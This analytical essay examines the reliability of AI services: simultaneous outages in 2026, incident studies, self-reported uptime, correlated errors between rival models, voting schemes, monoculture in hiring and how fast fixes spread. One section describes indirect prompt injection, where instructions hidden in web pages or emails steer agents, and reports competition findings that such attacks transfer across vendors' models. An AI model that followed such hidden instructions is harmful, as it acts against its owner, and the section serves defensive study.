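| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 7:43 | First fix at 8:17, then more errors until 9:15 or 9:55 | "Routing error" |

Google never confirmed a Gemini outage. It did acknowledge a partial fault affecting newly created API keys, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, also had trouble and blamed Grok and Claude. Walker (2026) wrote that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

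The evidence for a common cause is strongest for Claude and Grok, which began failing within minutes of each other. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic is a compute partner, having agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, one of the Memphis data centres. However, Anthropic has not named Memphis as the cause, and it also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It had given more detail on 28 August, when it blamed "an issue with an upstream cloud provider" for faults in Claude Code on the web and Cowork. A separate fault in one Claude model, Sonnet 5, ended about half an hour before the main outage began.

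If Memphis was the cause, the rival that a customer might have picked as a backup for Claude was also renting computing capacity to Anthropic. When Chu and colleagues collected their data, they could describe OpenAI as an Azure customer and Anthropic as a Google Cloud customer. By 2026 Anthropic was renting from several companies, including a competitor.

ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to the other two. It started more than an hour after them, and some X users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the trouble at Codex, the obvious alternative for Claude Code users. Other details fit less well. OpenAI described a routing error and applied its first fix 34 minutes after the error began. The incident it logged covered 15 parts of ChatGPT and four of Codex, and Notebookcheck's report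 doesn't mention the API, where gateways would have sent redirected requests.

User complaints also give little support to the idea of a stampede to ChatGPT. Complaints on Downdetector, a site where people report outages, peaked in the United States at about 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok, compared with more than 35,000 for ChatGPT. If complaints are even a rough guide to the number of users, Claude and Grok together had too few users to add more than a small fraction to ChatGPT's load. But complaints are a poor measure of how much work each user sends, and a few thousand programmers running agents can generate a lot of traffic.

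Other suggested causes have less support. Notebookcheck found no entry for Azure's East US region in Microsoft's incident record for that day, though much of the coverage blamed a failure there. Amazon and Google reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were running normally. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, no company has linked the incidents. The Memphis outage is the only cause a company has confirmed in any detail, and only for Grok.

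On 3 September, outages of ChatGPT and Claude overlapped for up to 93 minutes, about eight times the overlap expected in a whole year if the two failed independently. The expected overlap, about 11 minutes a year, is based on the availability each company reported in early September for the previous 90 days, which was 99.64 per cent for ChatGPT and 99.4 per cent for claude.ai.

Status pages often discount partial outages, counting them as shorter than they were. In Chu and colleagues' data, ChatGPT's outages lasted 1.9 times as long as the discounted total, and Claude's lasted 3.1 times as long. If the same were true in 2026, chance would produce about an hour of overlap a year, and 93 minutes would be unlucky but not extraordinary. So the overlap that morning proves little by itself about ChatGPT and Claude. Claude's and Grok's outages began at nearly the same time, which is better evidence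 of a shared cause than the overlap among all three.

### Failures in the cloud underneath

Cloud failures had already affected both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. University of Colorado OIT's *Service Restored* (2026), a notice to staff and students, said that OpenAI had trouble with ChatGPT, its API and Codex on 23 July and was working with a "downstream infrastructure provider" on a fix. Microsoft later published an incident report dated the same day about its West US region, which may be a coincidence. Anthropic's cloud trouble came five weeks later, on 28 August. Each fault affected one AI company's products, so a customer of both could have switched.

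The largest cloud outages affect far more than AI services. In October 2025, a fault in the address lookups for one of AWS's databases led to 315,342 complaints on Downdetector in the United States, and a routing failure at Azure nine days later led to 95,840, according to NoCode.tech.

A year after that, a "power event" stopped one of Google Cloud's three London zones, which are separate groups of data centres in the same region. The outage began at 7:08 a.m. UK time on 20 October 2026 and lasted about eight hours. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours. Some Lloyds and HSBC customers could not log in, and courts in England and Wales lost the video system they use for remote hearings. Google Cloud is a critical third party, a supplier that financial regulators oversee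 directly because many firms depend on it, so the FCA and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority asked it for more information.

Google Cloud's *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026) lists Google's speech-recognition service among the affected products, but not Gemini or Vertex AI, the platform through which Google sells access to models. It also lists services on which customers run their own programs, such as Compute Engine and Kubernetes Engine. An agent running on those services would have stopped even though its model was still available, just as Copilot's coding agent did in February.

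Google advised customers to move their work to another zone or region if they could. A firm with working copies of its systems in all three London zones should have been able to carry on, although some services in the rest of the region also had errors. The number of large organisations that went down suggests that they either had no copies elsewhere or had copies that did not take over. Scott Dawson, who runs the payments company DECTA UK, asked ITPro how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one.

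### What goes wrong inside a provider

Shared clouds cause some outages, but most originate inside one company. Two studies of Microsoft's internal records describe these internal causes. Microsoft staff or interns wrote both studies and withheld some raw numbers from each.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft's generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. They read the records of the most severe ones and sorted them by cause:

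| Cause | Share of severe incidents |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as worn-out chips, networks and storage | 27.2% |
| Wrong, missing or clashing configuration settings | 24.5% |
| Bugs in the code | 21.5% |
| Customers using the service incorrectly | 14.1% |
| Mistakes by operators, such as letting credentials expire | 12.7% |

Configuration, code and operator mistakes make up nearly 59 per cent of the faults in the study. A wrong setting at Microsoft does not break anything at Anthropic or Google, so faults like these do not make rivals fail together. Infrastructure faults can affect several providers at once, but most of those in the study were hardware maintenance failures, which would usually be limited to the machines concerned.

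In the second study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) analysed 156 incidents from a shorter and more recent period, April to June 2025, on a Microsoft platform that runs models for customers. About 60 per cent started in the inference engine, the software that runs a model on the chips. Of those, 40 per cent were timeouts and 29 per cent happened because the engine ran out of resources such as memory. These two faults therefore account for about four in ten of all incidents, and both tend to occur under heavy load. Rivals can face heavy load at the same time, because people work at similar hours and a failed provider's customers may all move to the next one, so overload could link companies that have no supplier in common.

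About 96 per cent of the incidents affected a single endpoint, an address where customers reach a model. This suggests that a large provider can contain most faults, but the sample leaves out the most severe incidents. Microsoft rates incidents from 0, the most critical, to 4, and Ranganathan and colleagues counted only those rated 2 or 2.5. An outage that took down a whole region would presumably rate 0 or 1 and so be excluded.

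Engineers resolved only 4.5 per cent of these incidents by sending traffic to a healthy endpoint or region. In 48 per cent they only watched until the problem cleared, and in 28 per cent they made an urgent change to code or settings. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that rerouting traffic resolved a similar share of the older incidents, 2.7 per cent. So even a provider with many regions seldom uses one as a backup for another, although Ranganathan and colleagues say doing so shortens outages and recommend automating it.

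### Do larger providers fail less?

If the case for large providers is right, they should fail less often, or recover sooner, than small ones. The only direct comparison available covers a few companies that are all large or growing fast. The table shows availability figures from Chu and colleagues alongside those Notebookcheck took from the companies' status pages on 4 September 2026.

| Service | From the start of its record to August 2024 | 90 days to early September 2026 |
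|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 99.64% |
| OpenAI API | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| Claude chatbot | 99.84% | 99.4% |
| Anthropic API | 99.92% | 99.5% |
| Character.AI | 99.59% | – |

In the earlier period, Claude, from the smaller company, was down about half as much as ChatGPT, and Anthropic's API less than half as much as OpenAI's. By 2026 the order had reversed. The share of time Claude was down had nearly quadrupled and the share for Anthropic's API had risen about sixfold, while the share for OpenAI's API had fallen to a third of its earlier level. At 2026 rates, a full year would bring about 32 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 53 for claude.ai, both well under the 88 hours in the earlier examples.

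User complaints show a similar pattern for 2026. Ookla, which runs Downdetector, counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports six such days across four AI products in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Microsoft's Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

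This measure can overstate outages at a growing service. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, so its median may be low, and ordinary growth could push many days past ten times that median. NoCode.tech notes that ChatGPT's median fell from 2,157 reports a day in April 2025 to 1,166 in April 2026, even though it had more than 900 million weekly users. ChatGPT still had the largest single spikes, with 67,567 reports on 2 December 2025 and 55,039 on 4 February 2026. Danielsson and Macrae expected this pattern of fewer everyday faults and occasional very large ones when banks moved to the cloud.

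An AI provider's reliability may depend more on how fast it grows than on its size. ChatGPT's incidents rose along with its traffic until 2024, and Anthropic's availability fell as demand for Claude surged. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that the number of generative-AI incidents at Microsoft rose nearly tenfold after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and that these incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38 per cent of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 14 per cent for the other services. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. Microsoft had the staff and money that are supposed to make large providers more reliable, but its engineers still needed time to learn how the new systems fail.

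None of this tests the central claim that large providers do better than small hosts. Character.AI is the only small company in the table and has the lowest availability, but it runs a consumer chatbot and does not sell models to agent developers. Chu and colleagues left out companies that let customers host their own models. Ookla's study covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, AWS and Azure, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*.

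### What uptime figures leave out

The companies report all the availability percentages in the table themselves, and their choices can affect the figures as much as the faults do. Under the common method that Chu and colleagues describe, a minute of "major" outage counts in full, while a minute of "partial" outage counts as 0.3 of a minute. The company decides which label applies. Anthropic classed 28 of Claude's 30 outages as partial, and OpenAI did so for 42 of ChatGPT's 70. With this weighting, ChatGPT had about twice as much downtime as Claude. If every minute counts in full, ChatGPT had only about 1.3 times as much, and availability falls to 99.36 per cent for ChatGPT and 99.50 per cent for Claude.

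On 4 September, OpenAI's status page gave Codex 100 per cent availability over 90 days, although OpenAI had logged an incident affecting four parts of Codex the day before. A complete two-hour outage would have lowered the figure to about 99.91 per cent. The errors may have been too mild for OpenAI to count as downtime, even if they stopped some people from using Codex that morning. OpenAI cautions that its figures combine all tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may be worse or better.

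Status pages can also be late. Complaints on Downdetector rose on 3 September before the companies posted anything, and OpenAI logged its incident 15 minutes after the routing error began, according to the start time it later gave. Only about 6 per cent of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected included an explanation of what had gone wrong, and Anthropic published no explanations for its API. Without knowing the causes, nobody outside the companies can tell whether simultaneous outages are a coincidence or the result of a shared supplier.

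Uptime also doesn't reflect wrong answers, because it counts only whether a service responds. In 14.5 per cent of the severe incidents that Chen, Yan and colleagues studied, the service responded normally but the output was poor or a content filter had malfunctioned.

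## Wrong or compromised output: do rival models share their errors?

For some users of agents, the wrong answers that uptime figures leave out cost more than outages do.

Security specialists normally use "integrity" to mean that nobody has tampered with a computation or message, as Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) do in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. A model's own mistake can harm a customer as much as an attacker's change, so it makes sense to count both as integrity failures, but they need different remedies. Allen and colleagues describe certificates that prove that a particular program produced a particular output. Such a certificate could reveal that a gateway had secretly swapped one model for a cheaper one, but it would be just as valid if the intended model gave a wrong answer.

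### Failures that nobody notices

An outage is usually obvious within minutes because programs receive errors or time out and customers complain. A gateway can then send the requests elsewhere. None of this happens when a model gives a wrong answer that looks normal. Failover software typically reacts to errors and delays, so it keeps sending work to the faulty model.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes how agents pass on and reinforce one another's errors, and can drift into a false consensus when they should be checking independently. In a team where one agent plans, one writes code and one checks it, a wrong plan leads to wrong code. If the checking agent compares the code only with the plan, it misses the error.

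The damage from wrong output also remains after the model is fixed. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices a day, around the clock. A ten-hour outage delays about 400 of them, and the agent can work through the backlog once service returns. If a bad update instead makes it misread 2 per cent of invoices for ten days, 200 of the 10,000 entries will be wrong, and nobody will know which ones. Rechecking every invoice at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours.

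A second provider protects against a wrong answer only if somebody compares the two answers and the second model hasn't made the same mistake.

### How often rivals choose the same wrong answer

The largest study of shared mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm and one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly.

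| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option when both are wrong | If models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Part of the models' agreement on wrong answers probably comes from the questions, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, a second model is less useful for catching the first one's mistakes when both tend to make the same ones.

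Models from the same company agreed more often on errors, but accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. There, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while agreement was about 13 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the effects were closer in size, at about 7 points for a shared company, 8 for a shared architecture and 5 for higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues conclude that models from different companies make more similar errors as they improve.

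Better models can share fewer errors in total even if they agree more often when both are wrong. Suppose two models are both wrong on 10 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong option half the time, so they share a wrong answer on 5 per cent of questions. If their successors are both wrong on only 2 per cent and choose the same wrong option three quarters of the time, they share a wrong answer on 1.5 per cent. But comparing the successors catches a smaller proportion of the errors that remain.

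Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. Buying both would have given a customer almost no diversity.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters in earlier research.

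However, this measure exaggerates the resemblance, because both errors in a pair are calculated from the same outcome. If half the events happened and two models independently gave random probabilities between 0 and 100 per cent, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. Spiro took the human range from another study rather than calculating it for these questions, so it may not be comparable. Better evidence of a shared error is that all three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

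Spiro also looked for signs that Metaculus users had absorbed the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared. He found none, but with 179 questions the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) includes a small comparison between companies, which Ding calls exploratory, using 46 graduate-level questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of them wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten. GPT-4.1 also chose the same wrong option as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong, and as Claude Opus 4.7 on six of 12. By chance, the models would have matched on 27 to 38 per cent of these questions, allowing for each model's habit of favouring certain options. The Opus result could be a coincidence. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and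 Ding cautions that some questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong official answer.

Asking the same model repeatedly is an even weaker check. Ding also analysed tests in which GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times. When at least 80 per cent of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

### Three models and a vote

Developers often send a question to several models and take the majority answer. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

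3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose that on half the questions the models share a single draw, meaning that all three are right or all three are wrong together. The majority is then wrong

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064

or 6.4 per cent of the time. Voting still removes more than a third of the errors, but with independent models it would have removed almost three quarters.

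When there are more than two options, the models can be wrong in different ways. If their errors are independent and two wrong models choose the same option 60 per cent of the time, as on Helm, a wrong answer wins a majority in about 1.7 per cent of votes. In roughly another 1.1 per cent, no answer wins a majority, so the user can at least see that the models disagree.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, gives a formula for how many independent votes a group of N voters is worth when ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

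N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as about 2.6 independent votes. In the yes-or-no example ρ is 0.5, so the three models count as 1.5 votes. As with correlated outages, adding more eventually adds almost nothing, because the number of independent votes can never exceed 1/ρ.

Larger groups do show this limit. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families of related designs but were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5 to 6.5 per cent of questions, the best model was right but related models outvoted it. Bugaud recovered some of these answers by taking a vote within each family first and then between families, which kept large families from dominating.

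When researchers compared a vote among models with the best single model, the single model was often more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions. The vote did worse than the best model because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

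In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in programming. They asked 12 models to solve 224 problems, left out solutions that failed basic tests, and simulated votes among the rest. The share of fully correct results rose from 88 per cent for single solutions to 91 per cent for votes among five. Votes that mixed models achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with 24 per cent for votes among five solutions from one model. No pair of models beat the best model on its own.

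These results favour relying on the best model, but only if the customer knows which one it is. The researchers had an answer key, whereas most companies have to judge models on new work. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example of how choosing by average accuracy can backfire. A group of mostly GPT models with an average accuracy of 81 per cent failed a question because nearly all of them made the same error, while a more varied group with an average of 72 per cent got it right. This is only one question, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

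Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models were less likely to fail the same tests as other models. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests, while Kim and colleagues measured whether two models chose the same wrong answer. Stronger models may avoid common programming mistakes, such as using methods that are too slow for large inputs, leaving more unusual ones. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, so neither study shows how similar the mistakes of today's leading models are.

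### Independently written programs

Engineers faced the same question decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs the programs side by side and uses the majority output. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

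Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than independent errors would explain, and on some tests eight failed together. The students gave similar answers when asked which parts of the task had given them the most trouble. Most people find the same parts of a problem hard, so working separately does not make their errors independent.

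Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misrepresenting it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to five AI agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Using 23 models and three programming languages, they produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. On 429 of the million main tests, two or more of those 48 programs failed, whereas about 115 such tests would be expected if their errors had been independent.

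Most failures came from the same geometrical mistake. Each program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them, for example when they lie almost in a line. The error appeared in programs from several vendors and in all three languages. No Codex program failed any test, so not all vendors shared the weakness.

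Ron and colleagues also took the majority result from every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they call strong evidence that the method is useful. But one program failed 10,469 tests, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting helped mainly by outvoting one very bad program. It helped much less against the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

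Designers can also use a second program without a vote, by triggering a fallback when the two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, where two different programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay, and the crew uses backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed.

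Stopping an agent whenever two models disagree turns an integrity failure into an availability failure, which people can see. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the agent acts on a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time and stops 18 per cent of the time. If the models always give the same answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest, with the same 10 per cent error rate on both halves, the agent acts on a wrong answer 5.5 per cent of the time and stops 9 per cent of the time. Shared errors therefore make the system appear to run more smoothly, because it stops less often, even though it acts on more wrong answers.

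Stopping is worthwhile if a person can look at the question and a delay does little harm, including when an agent is reviewing another agent's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company. A reviewer from a rival company is probably better than one from the same company, but its approval is still weaker evidence than it looks.

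### Attacks that work on several vendors' models

Attackers can cause wrong output through *indirect prompt injection*, in which they hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The agent may follow these instructions as if they came from its owner. Two public competitions invited people to attack agents and recorded which attacks also worked on other models.

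*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones. The weaker models were also vulnerable to many attacks originally aimed at other models. Models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses.

In the 2026 competition, some models resisted attacks much better than others. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), these differences probably come from the models themselves, because most models faced a similar number of participants and the number of attackers did not clearly affect the success rate. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so the results may overstate how easily attacks carry over without changes. But real attackers can also adapt their methods, so the results may be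 a fair guide to what a determined attacker could do.

Spreading agents over several providers contains attacks that exploit a weakness in one provider's models, but an attack strong enough to beat the most robust model may well work on the others too. Adding a weaker provider can even increase the risk. If a company's agents run on three models and pass messages to one another, an attacker may need to fool only the weakest. Using different models gives no protection if the attacker controls something the models share, such as a gateway.

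Another advantage of a provider that serves most agents is that it can look for misuse across all its customers and, when it recognises an attack on one, block it for the rest. Suppose an attacker tries a new trick 100 times across the whole market, and a provider has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each attempt it sees. A single provider would notice at least one attempt 63 per cent of the time. If five equal providers each saw 20 attempts, each would have only an 18 per cent chance of noticing any, and one that did would protect only its own customers. The five would do as well as a single provider if they immediately shared what they found.

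This advantage is greatest for misuse that leaves a pattern in the requests. A provider can spot the same hidden instruction arriving at hundreds of companies, but it has no comparable way to spot an invoice that its model has misread, because only the customer knows the correct amount. Some customers also do not want a provider to inspect their data. If a provider filters every customer's traffic, one mistake can affect all of them at once. Content filters malfunctioned in some of the severe incidents at Microsoft.

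### Rejected by the same model everywhere

If every employer screens applicants with the same model, a single error can get one person rejected everywhere. Researchers call the widespread use of one algorithm for decisions *algorithmic monoculture*. According to Kim and colleagues, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in theory that it can hurt employers by making the best applicants less likely to be hired. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) focused on applicants, particularly on *systemic exclusion*, where every employer rejects the same person.

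Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Twenty models from five companies rated the résumés, and each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all employers use the same model, they interview the same people, so 75 per cent of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 employers choose at random, only 0.3 per cent get none. When the 20 employers used varied models, about 20 per cent of applicants still got no interview, roughly the share expected if five or six employers chose at random.

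Some rejections may have been correct because the applicants were unsuitable for the job. The simulation also did not account for how many people each employer could hire. In a second simulation, 30 employers each hired one person from 60 applicants, and the applicants could choose among their offers.

The results supported predictions by Peng and Garg, who also worked on the study, that a monoculture can benefit some applicants. Employers that all used one model made offers to the same people, who could choose the job they liked best. On average, successful applicants got jobs higher on their own lists than when employers used different models. The same number of people found work either way. Applying to many employers also helped less. Someone who applied for 30 jobs was about twice as likely to find one as someone who applied for one, compared with about seven times as likely when employers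 ranked applicants at random.

Employers, by contrast, got the worst results from a single randomly chosen model, because strong applicants were less likely to get a job. They did best with the latest model from each of the five companies. Those models agreed with one another more than a random mixture did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

The average satisfaction of successful applicants leaves out anyone whom every employer rejects because of the same error. The simulation reassigned jobs among all applicants in each of its 1,500 runs, but a real person applies with much the same résumé for years, so a model that misreads an unusual career may misread it every time. The applicant sees only separate rejections, and no single employer can tell that the others made the same mistake.

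## How fast a fix reaches everyone

A shared model spreads corrections as widely as mistakes. If the provider of a résumé-screening model finds that the model misjudges applicants with unusual careers, it can fix the problem at once for every employer that rents the model. Employers that run their own copies each have to install the new version, and some never will. This speed may be the best practical argument for large providers, and researchers have spent more than twenty years measuring how quickly fixes reach users of ordinary software.

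### One flaw, two repairs

Suppose a researcher finds that a tool server that lets agents read a company's files also exposes files in folders that should be off limits.

If one company hosts the tool server for all its users, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately. An engineer reproduces it, writes a fix, tests it and installs it on a few machines. If nothing breaks, the company updates the rest, searches its logs for signs of an attack and replaces any passwords that may have leaked. Customers don't have to do anything, and the company can keep the flaw private until the repair is complete.

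If the tool server is open-source software that thousands of organisations run themselves, its maintainers release a fix by publishing a new version. Attackers can then compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Each organisation has to hear about the release, realise that it uses the software, test the new version with its agents, install it and restart. Many organisations *pin* their software, keeping it on one exact version until somebody changes the setting. Pinning keeps out fixes as well as malicious releases like LiteLLM's. If the flaw is in a library inside the tool server, the tool server's maintainers must first publish their own update, which adds to the delay.

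Flaws in a model follow the same pattern. The provider of a hosted model can replace it or filter its traffic. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

A repair has two parts, writing the fix and installing it everywhere. Hosting removes most of the delay in installing a fix but does not speed up writing it, and customers of a slow provider cannot repair the service themselves.

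### The patch half-life

The *patch half-life* is the time it takes for half of the affected systems to receive a fix. If the same proportion of the remaining systems is fixed each day, the vulnerable share shrinks exponentially. For a group with a half-life of T days, the daily rate k is ln 2 / T, or about 0.693 / T.

Some owners are quicker than others, so the whole population is a mixture of groups. If group 1 has a share s₁ of the systems and a rate k₁, and so on, the share still vulnerable t days after the fix comes out is

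V(t) = s₁e^(−k₁t) + s₂e^(−k₂t) + …

Adding up V over all the days gives the average time that a system stays exposed:

E = s₁/k₁ + s₂/k₂ + …

With a single group and a half-life of 30 days, E is 30 / 0.693, or about 43 days. The average is longer than the half-life because the slowest owners take much longer than the rest.

| Who has to install the fix | Time until half have it | Average exposure |
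|---|---|---|
| One operator, who takes two days | 2 days | 2 days |
| Every owner, with a half-life of 30 days | 30 days | 43 days |
| The operator for 60% of systems, and owners with a half-life of 30 days for the rest | 2 days | 18.5 days |
| Owners, half of them with a half-life of 3 days and half with 100 days | 11 days | 74 days |

In the last row, half the systems have the fix after 11 days, but the average exposure is far longer than in the second row. If the faster half patched instantly, the average would fall by only two days, while halving the slower group's half-life would cut it by 36 days.

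The times in the table are counted from when the fix exists. If a hosted provider takes six weeks longer to write its fix than open-source maintainers would, it loses nearly all its advantage over owners who patch with a 30-day half-life.

### What scans of real systems found

In *The Laws of Vulnerabilities 2.0*, Kandek (2009) used 104 million scans from 2008 to measure how quickly some 3,500 organisations fixed critical flaws. The half-life, or the time taken to fix half of the flaws, was 29.5 days overall. It was 21 days for service companies, 23 for financial firms, 38 for health care and 51 for manufacturers. Kandek worked for Qualys, which sold the scans, and organisations that pay for scanning may patch faster than others.

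The simple exponential model underestimated how many systems would stay vulnerable. At a half-life of 29.5 days, fewer than 1 per cent should still be vulnerable after seven months, but the share levelled off at 5 to 10 per cent. If 7 per cent of owners never install a fix and the rest patch at the measured rate, average exposure in the first year is about 65 days, and the 7 per cent account for nearly two fifths of that exposure.

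Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, which summarises several years of data from a security research firm, shows even longer delays for the slowest fixes. Organisations closed half of their flaws within a month, but 16 per cent stayed open for more than a year. Closing half the flaws took 36 days on Microsoft systems and 369 days on network appliances. Flaws with the highest severity scores were among the slowest to close.

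Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, shows that a well-known fix can spread quickly without reaching everyone. The flaw let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL's developers published the fix on 7 April 2014. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that 24 to 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. Two days later the share was 11 per cent, which implies that it was halving every one to two days. Patching then slowed and levelled off after about two weeks, and 3 per cent of the sites were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement.

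The largest sites were much faster. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, and all but five of the 100 were safe within 24 hours. This fits the claim that large operators repair things sooner, but some of them also had a head start. A Google employee found the flaw, and Google patched its own servers on 21 March, 11 days before it told OpenSSL's developers. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver other companies' websites, heard privately and patched before the announcement, so Cloudflare's customers were protected well before most other sites had heard of the problem. Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, learned of the flaw only when everyone else did. The first attack in the traffic that Durumeric and colleagues monitored came about 21 hours after the announcement.

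Hosting companies' decisions about when to patch affected many systems at once. Two days after the announcement, more than half of the vulnerable machines that the researchers found were in only ten networks. Two weeks later, a few hosting companies patched large numbers of machines, and the vulnerable share of encrypted servers across the internet fell from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent in a single day. By then, their customers had been exposed for more than two weeks.

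Durumeric and colleagues also tested whether warnings help. They randomly divided the contacts for vulnerable machines into two groups and emailed one group first. After eight days, 39.5 per cent of that group had started patching, compared with 26.8 per cent of the others. When many separate owners run the software, then, scanning for vulnerable machines and warning their owners can provide some of the speed of a central operator. The researchers left out embedded devices such as routers, which made up 56 per cent of the vulnerable machines, because the people running them probably had no way to install a fix.

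Another set of scans shows that a single half-life can be misleading. Robert Graham, a security researcher, counted 615,268 vulnerable machines soon after the announcement and 318,239 a month later, according to Threatpost. Those two scans give a half-life of about a month, but his third found 309,197 vulnerable machines, only 3 per cent fewer than the second.

A software company can speed up installation without hosting the software, as browser makers do with automatic updates. Kandek cites research on how well those updates worked in 2009. The last column assumes a steady pace of installation.

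| Browser | Users on the latest version after ten days | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | over 90% | about 3 days |
| Firefox | over 80% | about 4 days |
| Safari | 40% | about 14 days |
| Opera | 20% | about 31 days |

Chrome was less than a year old at the time, while Apple, which made Safari, had a much larger share of the browser market. The design of the update system explains the difference more than market share does.

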